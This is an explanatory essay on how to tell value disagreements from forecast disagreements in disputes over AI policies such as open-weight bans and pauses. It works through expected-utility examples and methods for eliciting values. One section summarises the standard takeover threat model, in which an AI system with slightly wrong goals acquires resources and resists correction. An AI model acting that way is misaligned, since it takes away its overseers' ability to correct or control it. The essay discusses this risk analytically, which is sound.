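# Telling value disagreements from forecast disagreements in disputes over AI policy

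## How people can disagree about whether an AI policy helps or harms

People who all want to prevent an AI catastrophe often disagree about whether a particular policy would help. One example is a law that would bar companies from publishing the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that its developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Under such a law, a company could still sell access to a frontier model over the internet.

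Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, has called for a ban of this kind. *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre) reports that he compared publishing the weights of big models to letting people buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, a chain of electronics shops. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, worries instead about concentrated power. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) quotes an essay in which he rejected the idea that the only safe path is "an extreme concentration of power". *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by the blogger pgasawa, describes a camp that goes further and regards the consolidation of power around AI as the greatest existential risk. So one informed person can support the law to protect against catastrophe while another opposes it for the same reason.

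People can disagree about the sign of a policy, meaning whether it makes things better overall (positive) or worse (negative) than a stated alternative. It is hard to tell from their public statements why they disagree. Someone who warns about concentrated power may think the policy is likely to cause it, or may consider it a worse outcome than other people do, or both.

### Three policies and three feared outcomes

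One of three policies that divide people in this way is restricting open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI also signed, defends the practice. The signers concede that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still see openness as a path to safety, because many outside researchers can find and fix flaws, and because relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. Restrictions can stop short of a ban. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 US bill that would forbid developers to deploy the most advanced models, including by open release, unless they took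 part in a federal evaluation program. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a risk assessment of each model.

Centralization means placing the most advanced AI development in one project instead of several. Supporters hope that a single project would have no rival to race against, while opponents worry that nobody else could check it.

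A pause deliberately slows or halts frontier AI development, with a stated scope, length and end condition. Proposals differ widely in these details. According to Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument*, Hinton and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio want governments to be ready to order pauses when worrying capabilities appear. The activist group PauseAI wants to ban training runs above a set size until researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence built with current techniques to kill everyone, wants a global treaty that enforces shutdowns. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a milder petition, which asked the US government to create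 international tools for slowing development if AI begins to advance beyond human control.

The same three fears recur in the arguments over all three policies. One is misuse, in which people use AI to do large-scale harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers repurposed an AI drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The worry is that similar tools, together with cheap gene synthesis, will enable small groups or even individuals to make biological weapons.

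In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the usual argument for this risk. Its first premise is that developers cannot specify exactly what they want from a system. Its second is that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and acquires resources, so a system with slightly wrong goals will tend to resist correction. The conclusion is that if AI systems also improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence, people will probably be unable to overcome that resistance.

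Concentration means a small group using AI to gain lasting, unaccountable power. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a few people controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals, so that the whole world might come to reflect their peculiar values. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed a version of this as his first worry in a July 2026 statement on open weights, with misuse and misaligned AI second. His worry was that an authoritarian government might use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more deeply than before.

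### What counts as a catastrophe

An outcome definition specifies which end states count as a catastrophe, and people in these disputes use several. The narrowest common one is human extinction. Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean extinction, since most current discussion of AI risk is about that. Another is permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose for good the ability to decide their own future, whether or not they survive. A takeover that left everyone alive and comfortable but without a say would count as disempowerment.

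A third definition is the lasting loss of most of humanity's potential. For Bostrom in 2002, an existential risk is one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divided such outcomes into four classes:

- human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity (roughly, as much control over nature as is feasible);
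- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches that maturity;
- flawed realization, in which humanity reaches it in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can later put right;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity gets there with good prospects and then loses them for good.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) has a shorter list: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization is intact but stuck in a form with little or no value.

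Whether a stable world dictatorship counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. Suppose a small group uses AI to rule the whole world. Surveillance makes revolt impossible, no one outside the group ever gains a say, and billions of people go on living in tolerable health. This is not a catastrophe if only extinction counts as one. In Ord's terms it is an unrecoverable dystopia and therefore an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 paper also includes a repressive global regime among the existential risks, provided it is stable. It classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover, but adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. The answer is unclear under the disempowerment definition, because a few humans still hold power. Someone who takes the definition to cover only AI control will say the scenario doesn't qualify, while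 someone thinking of the billions without power will say it does.

An outcome can also meet one of these definitions without clearly meeting another. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include machines. If AI systems took control from humans and built a flourishing civilization of their own, humans would be permanently disempowered, but arguably most of humanity's potential, in Bostrom's sense, would survive.

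The difficulty arises partly because some of the definitions already contain a value judgment. Bostrom points out in the 2013 paper that extinction and stagnation are descriptive categories, but classifying a future as a flawed realization requires judging how good it is. Two people could know every fact about the dictatorship and still disagree about whether it belongs on the list. Philosophers have not agreed on the general concept of existential catastrophe either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define it by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value, among other choices.

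Lawmakers apply the word "catastrophic" to far smaller events than Bostrom does. ArcaMax reported that a draft US bill of June 2026 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. If one person uses that threshold and another uses Bostrom's, they can argue at length about the probability of an AI catastrophe without contradicting each other.

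### The net value of a policy

A definition of existential catastrophe only sorts end states into catastrophes and everything else. To judge a policy, a person also needs outcome values, meaning how good or bad they consider each end state relative to the others. Bostrom separates the two, counting premature extinction as an existential catastrophe even in cases that some theories of value would rate as fairly benign.

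Decision theorists combine values with probabilities by calculating expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains this as a weighted average: take the utility of each possible outcome of an act and weight it by the probability that the act leads to that outcome. The net value of a policy is then its expected utility minus the expected utility of the alternative, which simplifies to

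V = Σ Δpᵢ × vᵢ

The letter i stands for any one outcome on the list, such as takeover. Δpᵢ ("delta p") is the probability of that outcome under the policy minus its probability under the alternative. A person's estimate of this change is their effect forecast, which is negative if they expect the policy to make the outcome less likely. vᵢ is the outcome value, which is negative for bad outcomes. V is the result of multiplying Δpᵢ by vᵢ for each outcome and adding up the products, with Σ standing for the addition. If V is above zero, the policy has a positive sign.

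The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* notes that the unit and zero point of the value scale can be chosen freely. Assigning zero to a world in which none of the feared outcomes happens is convenient because that world then drops out of the sum. The choice of zero point cannot affect whether the policy is judged to help or harm. If the list of outcomes is complete and the outcomes do not overlap, their probabilities add up to one with or without the policy, so the changes in probability add up to zero. Raising every value by the same amount therefore does not change V.

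Suppose four people compare the closed-weights law with having no such law. All four assign a value of −100 to takeover and −30 to a misuse disaster that kills a great many people without ending civilization. The numbers are invented, and the changes in probability are in percentage points.

| Person | Change in misuse | Change in takeover | Change in concentration | Value of concentration | Net value |
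|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | −3 | −1 | +3 | −20 | +1.3 |
| Opponent with different forecasts | −1 | 0 | +5 | −20 | −0.7 |
| Opponent with different values | −3 | −1 | +3 | −100 | −1.1 |
| Opponent who differs on both | −1 | 0 | +5 | −100 | −4.7 |

The supporter's total is 0.9 for less misuse, plus 1.0 for a lower risk of takeover, minus 0.6 for more concentration of power. One opponent has the same values but expects the law to stop less misuse and concentrate more power than the supporter does. Another accepts all the supporter's forecasts but thinks a permanent dictatorship is as bad as a takeover. All three opponents might well make the same public objection, that the law would put too much power in too few hands.

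How people define a catastrophe also affects the total. Someone who counts only extinction may leave the dictatorship off the list, which is the same as giving it a value of zero. The supporter's total would then rise to +1.9.

People can also reach the same verdict by different routes. Amodei and the signers of the open letter all oppose a blanket ban on open weights. The signers argue that open models help defenders and make safeguards easier to develop. Amodei thinks the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defense takes years. He opposes a ban on the use of open models by US businesses because he expects it to do nothing about misuse: the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. The writer danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, fears takeover above all and wants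 frontier development stopped, yet sees no need to ban open weights, since current open models are too weak to begin improving themselves. In terms of the formula, danielms gives takeover a terrible value and expects a ban to change its probability very little. (danielms works at a company that serves open-weight models, and says so.)

Whether someone thinks a policy helps or harms also depends on what they compare it with. Amodei favors mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. A person might think the closed-weights law is better than doing nothing but worse than mandatory testing, so two people who compare the law with different alternatives may only appear to disagree.

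Not everyone accepts expected utility as the right rule. A companion entry in the same encyclopedia, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that people cannot compare on one scale, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. A very risk-averse person could accept every number used by the opponent who has different forecasts and still support the law, if they gave enough extra weight to the worst outcomes. By those forecasts, the law makes a misuse disaster less likely, does not change the chance of takeover, and raises the chance of only the mildest of the three outcomes.

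### Why the source of a disagreement matters

Evidence can change a forecast. Amodei and the letter's signers disagree about whether broad access to capable models helps attackers more than defenders, and Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to find out. No such test could establish whether a lasting dictatorship is a fifth as bad as a takeover or equally bad. Facts about life under the regime would be relevant, but people would still have to decide how much weight to give freedom, survival and the lives of later generations. Bostrom illustrates the point with a fully reliable genie that grants humanity any future it asks for, so that humanity could choose badly even with no doubt about the consequences.

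Forecasts are also hard to settle. The Cosmos Institute observes that nobody has seen superintelligence and that the available evidence is compatible with opposite conclusions about it. Still, two people who disagree about a forecast can at least look for an observation that would change one person's mind. This matters in practice because disputes about AI risk seem to be mostly about causes and forecasts, according to *Why They Disagree* (2025).

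When people don't know the source of a disagreement, they tend to attribute it to bad motives. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) describes a conference in August 2026 at which the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused prominent AI companies of spreading fear in order to get laws against open weights. Amodei complains of a similar charge against Anthropic. Commercial motives may well play a part, and it is reasonable to ask about them. But Ng also doubts that AI could take over the world, while Hinton, on the same stage, took the loss of control seriously. Their forecasts differ, and would still differ if no company were acting out of self-interest.

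The two sides can find the source of such a disagreement by listing the possible outcomes together. Each side states how bad each outcome would be and forecasts how the policy would change its probability, with both sides comparing the policy to the same alternative. They then recalculate each side's verdict twice, once with the other side's values and once with the other side's forecasts, to see which swap changes the verdict from "helps" to "harms" or the reverse.

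## Listing the outcomes and asking how bad each would be

The first step is to replace the word "catastrophe" with a list of outcomes that both sides describe in the same neutral terms. "A global tyranny" and "a stable world order" could refer to the same future, but each phrase includes a judgment of it. With a neutral description, such as "a few hundred people control every army, and nobody else can ever remove them", listeners can judge that future for themselves.

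### Banning the contested word

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a test for whether people really disagree or are only using a word differently. He starts with an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who argue about whether he goes round it agree on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment.

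Chalmers calls a dispute wholly verbal when it arises only because the parties disagree about what some expression means. To test whether a dispute is wholly verbal, the parties ban the expression and look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that would help settle the original question. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they can't, it probably was. When the new sentence contains another word whose meaning they may disagree about, they ban that word too and repeat the test.

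Suppose one person says that a permanent world dictatorship is an existential risk and another denies it. They stop using "existential" and near-synonyms such as "catastrophic", and describe the outcome instead. They agree that billions of people would live on under the regime and that nobody could ever end it. The first person says this would be nearly as bad as everyone dying. If the second agrees, they were only arguing about a label. If the second thinks it would be far less bad, they disagree about values. They would have disagreed about a forecast if the second had been sure that someone would overthrow the regime within a century.

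Chalmers also suggests giving each rival definition its own numbered term. "Existential-1" could mean extinction and "existential-2" the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The parties can then ask whether governments should spend as much to prevent the second as the first.

The word "potential" needs the same treatment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses it to define existential risk, but this leaves open which futures qualify. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that a long future without industry would be a disaster to someone who measures potential by technology, but might not seem terrible to someone who prizes virtue, freedom or equality.

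Chalmers notes that if "good" were the only moral word in a language, banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. So "better" and "worse" should not be banned. If two people agree on every fact about two futures but disagree about which is worse, they disagree about values.

The test can also reveal that two people agree only in words. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, gives the researchers' median answer as 5%. Two respondents could both have answered 5%, one thinking of extinction and the other of a comfortable but powerless humanity.

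### Whether "existential" should mean extinction

People on both sides of the debate over AI risk use these words loosely. Swoboda and colleagues found that Joy Buolamwini, who criticizes the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly distinguishing them. The AI entrepreneur Aidan Gomez, another critic, uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Among those who take the danger seriously, Bengio appears to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use two of those three terms in a well-known overview without explaining how they differ.

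Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving "existential" mainly for extinction. This has advantages. Whether any humans are alive is a question of fact, at least once people have decided whether modified descendants count as human. Cremer and Kemp argue that people with many different moral theories can agree that extinction is bad, but that it is much harder to agree on which futures are worth protecting. The narrow meaning would also prevent a mistake they see repeatedly in the media, which report Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

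But much of the literature doesn't fit the proposal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "existential" for a process in which AI gradually replaces human labor and judgment until people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also counts permanent disempowerment as existential, even if people remain numerous and prosperous.

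A more serious problem is that the word "existential" affects priorities. Chalmers observes that whether a community calls an act "torture" or "terrorism" can change how people treat it, even if a philosopher could dissolve the question by distinguishing senses of the word. "Existential" has some of the same effect. If a government set up an office for existential risk under the narrow definition, the office would not cover permanent dictatorship, even though nobody had argued that dictatorship mattered less. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* holds that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse.

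The proposal is a good rule for reporting probabilities but a poor guide to what governments should prevent. People comparing policies can avoid the problem by not using the word. Cremer and Kemp similarly recommend that the whole field study how likely catastrophes and extinction are separately from how bad they would be, though they concede that risk analysis will always involve some value judgments.

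### Writing the list

Each entry should specify who holds power, who is alive and whether people could reverse the situation. These details resemble the three dimensions Sienicki and Sienicki use to describe extreme outcomes: biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilization, and meaningful human influence. They also warn against confusing a low chance of recovery with irreversibility. For example, "nobody could ever remove the rulers" describes an end state, but "probably nobody will remove the rulers" is a forecast.

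Two invented people, Ana and Ben, might agree on this list:

| End state | Who holds power | Who is alive | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | AI systems | Some humans or none | No |
| Permanent concentration | A few hundred people, using AI | Almost everyone, in tolerable health | No |
| Misuse disaster | Many governments, as now | All but about 100 million people | Yes, apart from the deaths |
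| Early benefits | Many governments, as now | Almost everyone, with cures for major diseases decades sooner | Yes |
| None of these | Many governments, as now | Almost everyone | Yes |

The entries must not overlap. If a future appeared in two rows, the formula for a policy's net value would count it twice. One way to prevent this is to sort futures with a series of questions. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) does this for the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. The questions are whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. These questions sort futures by cause, but the method also works for sorting them by end state.

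Some futures fit more than one row. For example, an engineered pandemic might lead to emergency rule that never ends. Ana and Ben file each future under the state it ends in, so this one counts as permanent concentration. They may also need to split a row if either of them thinks some outcomes in it are worse than others. Both consider a takeover equally bad with or without survivors, so they need only one row for it.

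Good outcomes belong on the list because a policy can prevent or delay them. If the list included only disasters, a policy that stopped all AI research would seem to have no downside. A good outcome adds nothing to the sum if the policy leaves its probability unchanged. To keep their arithmetic short, Ana and Ben will assume that this probability stays the same for early benefits.

### Measuring badness with a gamble

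Asking people which outcome worries them most is a poor way to learn their values, since they may worry about it because it is terrible or because it seems likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about severity and likelihood separately and had them choose their top three concerns for the years to 2030. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among 24 risks as a concern but only twentieth for severity.

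Health economists use a more exact method, the standard gamble, to measure how bad people consider an illness to be. YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016) explains that the researcher offers a choice between living in a given state of health for some years and taking a gamble that brings either full health for the same period or immediate death. The researcher varies the chance of death until the person has no preference. Someone who has no preference when the chance of survival is 75% values the state of health at 0.75, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

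The same method works for the end states on the list. Suppose Ana faces permanent concentration for certain unless she takes a gamble. The gamble leads to takeover with probability p and otherwise to "none of these", which has a value of zero. If p is tiny she gambles, and if it is close to 100% she puts up with the dictatorship. At the value of p where she has no preference, the two options have the same expected value:

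v(concentration) = p × v(takeover) + (1 − p) × 0

With takeover fixed at −100, the value of another outcome is −100 times p, where p is the highest chance of takeover a person would accept to escape that outcome. Ana would accept up to a 20% chance to escape permanent concentration of power, so she gives it −20. She thinks people under the regime could still have families, friendships and most of what makes life worth living. Ben would accept up to 90%, so he gives it −90. He thinks a humanity that can never again correct its rulers has lost nearly everything. Both would accept up to a 10% chance of takeover to escape the misuse disaster, so both give it −10.

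They can check these numbers against each other with a gamble that doesn't involve takeover. To escape a certain misuse disaster, Ana should accept up to a 50% chance of permanent concentration, because half of −20 is −10. Ben should accept only about an 11% chance. If either gives a very different answer, they should reconsider their earlier answers.

Some people consider a permanent dystopia worse than takeover, and they would take the gamble at any value of p. They have to be asked instead what chance of the dystopia they would accept to escape a certain takeover. An answer of 50% puts the dystopia at −200. To value a good outcome, people choose between "none of these" for certain and a gamble that brings either takeover or the good outcome. Someone who would accept at most a 1% risk of takeover for a 99% chance of early benefits values those benefits at about +1.

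The numbers are rough. YHEC cautions that the standard gamble requires people to interpret complex probabilities and assumes that they don't value certainty for its own sake. Someone who does will accept too small a risk of takeover, which makes the other outcome look milder than they think it is. One remedy is to make both options risky. If Ana has no preference between a 10% chance of concentration and a 2% chance of takeover, concentration is still a fifth as bad for her. Brazier found that two versions of the standard gamble produced significantly different values, and that the order of the questions mattered too. A difference between −20 and −25 may therefore mean little, but the gap between Ana's −20 and Ben's −90 is much less likely to come from the wording.

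### Forecasts hidden inside an outcome

Ana might instead have given permanent concentration −20 because she expects dictatorships to collapse anyway, which is a forecast. In a post for Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that if totalitarian regimes are short-lived by nature, totalitarianism "probably does not count" as a global catastrophic risk. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. But Caplan thought that this might have been luck, and that any technology that solved the problem of succession would be very dangerous.

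People who study AI disagree about whether it would make authoritarian regimes more secure. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that a regime with unrivaled power and AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human could store exact copies of its goals, give all its essential work to loyal machines and last for millions of years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise expects permanent loyalty to be much easier to get from AIs than from human supporters. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because they will be unable to control or punish autonomous AI agents and will have many redundant, disaffected citizens.

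Whoever is right about whether the regime would fall, that question belongs with the effect forecasts. To keep it out of the outcome value, Ben can ask Ana to suppose that the regime is certain never to fall. If her answer moved to −80, her original −20 would have combined a value with a forecast. For example, she might have given −80 to a regime that lasts forever and −5 to one that collapses, and thought the first had a 20% chance, which averages to −20 (0.2 × −80 + 0.8 × −5). The list would then need a separate row for a dictatorship that ends. But Ana stays at −20 even when she supposes the regime is permanent, so the number reflects her values.

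An experiment shows how much such assumptions can matter. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked British participants to compare a world with no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these participants which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Only 23% chose the step to extinction. In a group that first read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, 50% did. In a third group, which read that this long future would be better than today in every conceivable way, 77% did. An American sample showed the same pattern.

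The participants who were given no description of the aftermath had to either imagine it or ignore it, and we can't tell from their answers alone which they did. So each outcome on a list should come with a description of what follows from it and of what the future would be like if the disaster did not happen.

Another common hidden forecast concerns the character of whoever ends up in power. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans toward thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI one. He argues that developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, whereas a person willing to seize the world is likely to be unusually selfish or cruel. A commenter on LessWrong, where the piece also appeared, recalled that several people there had considered the question and reached the opposite conclusion. They may well share Davidson's values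 but expect AI systems to behave differently than he does. Ana and Ben avoid having to forecast the character of human rulers by specifying that the regime keeps almost everyone in tolerable health.

### Insensitivity to scale

People's answers often don't grow with the size of the harm. *Beyond ordinal scales* cites the classic study by Desvousges and colleagues, who found that people would pay very similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds. The paper adds that researchers still debate how widespread the effect is. When human lives are at risk, psychologists call one version of this effect "psychophysical numbing", which *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* describes as a curve that flattens as the number of people in danger rises.

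A person might therefore accept the same 10% risk of takeover to avoid a misuse disaster that kills one million people as to avoid one that kills 100 million. Ana and Ben can test for this by answering the question for both death tolls. If either of them gives the same answer twice, that person should ask whether they really believe the other 99 million deaths don't make the disaster any worse. If the answers differ, but by much less than the death tolls do, that could be a considered view, in which case they should keep it.

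### Refusal to trade one outcome for another

Some people will not answer. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* describes how people often respond to forced choices by saying that such a choice never comes up in real life or that one of the options is impossible. Both are claims about how the world works, so the person can record them as forecasts and then answer as if the choice were real.

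Others object on principle that no risk of takeover is ever acceptable. Taken literally, this means accepting a certain and permanent dictatorship to avoid a one in a billion chance of takeover. It also makes p zero for every other bad outcome, so those outcomes would matter only in choosing between policies with exactly the same risk of takeover. Few people who make this objection are likely to want that. It often helps to point out that every available policy, including doing nothing, carries some risk of takeover, and to ask which of two risky policies they would choose.

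If they still can't give a number, a range may be enough. Someone who is sure only that permanent concentration is somewhere between half as bad as takeover and equally bad has placed it between −50 and −100. If a policy is net positive at both ends of that range, or net negative at both, the exact number doesn't change the verdict.

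## Forecasting how the policy changes each outcome

In the second step, each side forecasts every outcome on the list twice, once with the policy and once without it. The difference is their effect forecast. If Ana gives a misuse disaster a 3% chance under the closed-weights law and a 4% chance without it, her effect forecast for misuse is −1 percentage point.

Researchers sometimes collect forecasts in such pairs. The 272 experts who ranked 24 AI risks also estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities at 12% with efforts to reduce the risk and at more than 20% without them. So they expect those efforts to lower the risk by at least 8 percentage points. We can't infer what any single law would contribute,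 since "efforts" could cover many laws and voluntary measures.

### Why P(doom) does not reveal a policy's sign

People often sum up their views on AI risk as "P(doom)", their probability that AI will lead to a catastrophe. We can't infer from P(doom) alone whether they think a policy helps. Someone with a P(doom) of 50% may expect the same 50% with or without a closed-weights law, so their effect forecast is zero. Someone with a P(doom) of 2% who thinks the law would halve it has an effect forecast of −1 percentage point, and so has more reason to support the law. The blogger danielms, who fears takeover but sees no need to ban open weights, is close to the first case.

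A person's P(doom) limits how much they can expect a policy to reduce that risk. Someone who puts it at 2% can't expect any policy to lower it by more than 2 percentage points.

The change in P(doom) isn't enough to judge a policy, because some catastrophes are worse than others. Suppose a policy makes a misuse disaster 2 percentage points less likely and AI takeover 1 point more likely. The total chance of catastrophe falls by a point. But Ana and Ben both consider takeover ten times as bad as the misuse disaster, so they would conclude that the policy does harm.

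### Fixing the policy and the alternative

Two people can only compare effect forecasts if they have the same policy in mind. "Closed weights" could mean several policies. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers that would let a developer publish the weights of some powerful models after testing them. A flat ban would forbid this whatever the test results. Ana and Ben settle on a US law that, from 2027, bans companies from publishing the weights of any new model above a set level of capability but leaves models already online where they are.

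Next they need a realistic alternative. They choose a continuation of present US policy, under which safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary, according to a Belfer Center report. The world would keep changing without the law, so they have to forecast that too, including what an attacker could download anyway. OpenAI's researchers faced this question before publishing the weights of one of their models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they trained a version of it to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, then compared it with three open models that other companies had already released. It was slightly better than one rival on one test, comparable to another on a second, and indistinguishable from all three on a third. The researchers had not trained the rivals in the same way, so they probably underestimated what the rivals could do.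 When similar models are already available, withholding one more changes the risk very little, even if that model is dangerous.

The forecast's end date matters because a law may only delay access. *Beyond the Binary* notes that open models catch up with closed ones within a few months. If foreign developers kept publishing at that pace, a US ban might keep a given capability from attackers for months, or perhaps a year or two. That could noticeably lower the risk in 2028 but barely affect the total risk up to 2050, unless people used the extra time to build defenses. Ana and Ben choose 2050 because takeover and permanent concentration of power may take longer to develop than a misuse disaster.

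They should also agree on whom the law binds, but each has to forecast who will obey it. Two of the models OpenAI used for comparison came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, and a US law would not stop those companies from publishing in China. Ben expects other countries to leave their open models online, while Ana thinks several would copy the law.

Finally, governments often fail to carry out a policy as written. A court might strike out part of the law, or the agency in charge might never get the staff to enforce it. Ana thinks there is a 60% chance of full enforcement, which would make a misuse disaster 1.5 points less likely. She gives weak enforcement the other 40% and expects it to achieve only 0.25 points. Her effect forecast is the weighted average:

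0.6 × (−1.5) + 0.4 × (−0.25) = −1.0

It helps to state these parts separately, because different evidence bears on each. A person who objects that a law "would never work" may mean that nobody would enforce it, or that it would fail even if everyone obeyed it.

### What a policy causes and what its adoption indicates

A subtler error in forecasting a law's effect is to mistake the conditions that led to the law for its results. Governments tend to pass strict laws when they are frightened, so the passage of a strict law may be a sign of danger even if the law makes everyone safer.

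In 500 of 1,000 hypothetical futures, a frightening AI-assisted attack happens in 2027, and the chance of a later misuse disaster without the law is 10%. The other 500 are calm, and that chance is 2%. The law would halve the risk in both kinds of future. Congress passes it in 400 of the futures with an attack and 100 of the calm ones.

| | Futures | Disasters | Share with a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
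| Congress passes the law | 500 | 21 | 4.2% |
| Congress does not pass it | 500 | 18 | 3.6% |

Disasters are more common in the futures with the law, even though the law prevents half the disasters that would otherwise happen. If Congress passed it in all 1,000 futures, there would be 30 disasters, and if it never did, there would be 60. The effect forecast should be the difference between the two, −3 percentage points. Someone who compared the rows of the table would get +0.6 and conclude that the law was harmful.

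*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, uses vitamin D to explain the distinction. People with high levels of it are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all. An effect forecast requires P(A|do(B)), the probability of A when someone brings B about, rather than P(A|B), the probability of A when we observe B.

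Dynomight criticizes futarchy, a proposal to make decisions with prediction markets, where people bet on what would happen under each option. One example is a market on the risk of nuclear war if President Trump ordered a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Bettors would consider that the zone itself could lead to fighting with Russia. They would also take the order as a sign that Trump was in a mood to do other dangerous things, and the price would mix the two. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* makes the same point about a market on whether the US would suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. In its example, who leads North Korea affects both the election and the chance of an attack, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other.

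Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, disagrees. In a reply to Dynomight, he argued that prices would converge on the estimate that wins the most bets, and that decisions should use that estimate. But in 2013 he had acknowledged that prices can be seriously distorted when the people deciding know things that traders don't. Ana and Ben don't have to settle this, because they aren't taking their forecasts from a market and can ask each other the causal question directly.

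A forecaster can estimate what a law would change by imagining that a lottery decides tomorrow whether it takes effect. The lottery's result isn't evidence about how dangerous the world is, so any difference between the forecasts with and without the law must come from the law itself. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (2013) gives a similar rule for economists. A coffee price of $7 is evidence about the other forces acting on the market if the market set it, but not if a government fixed it. A forecaster should therefore keep what they knew about the market before the intervention and change only the price.

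If the law drove American researchers abroad or led China to publish more models, those reactions would still count as effects of the law, however indirect.

### The biorisk study

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to give numerical estimates of the effects of measures that include closed weights. Its participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute summarizes the study in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

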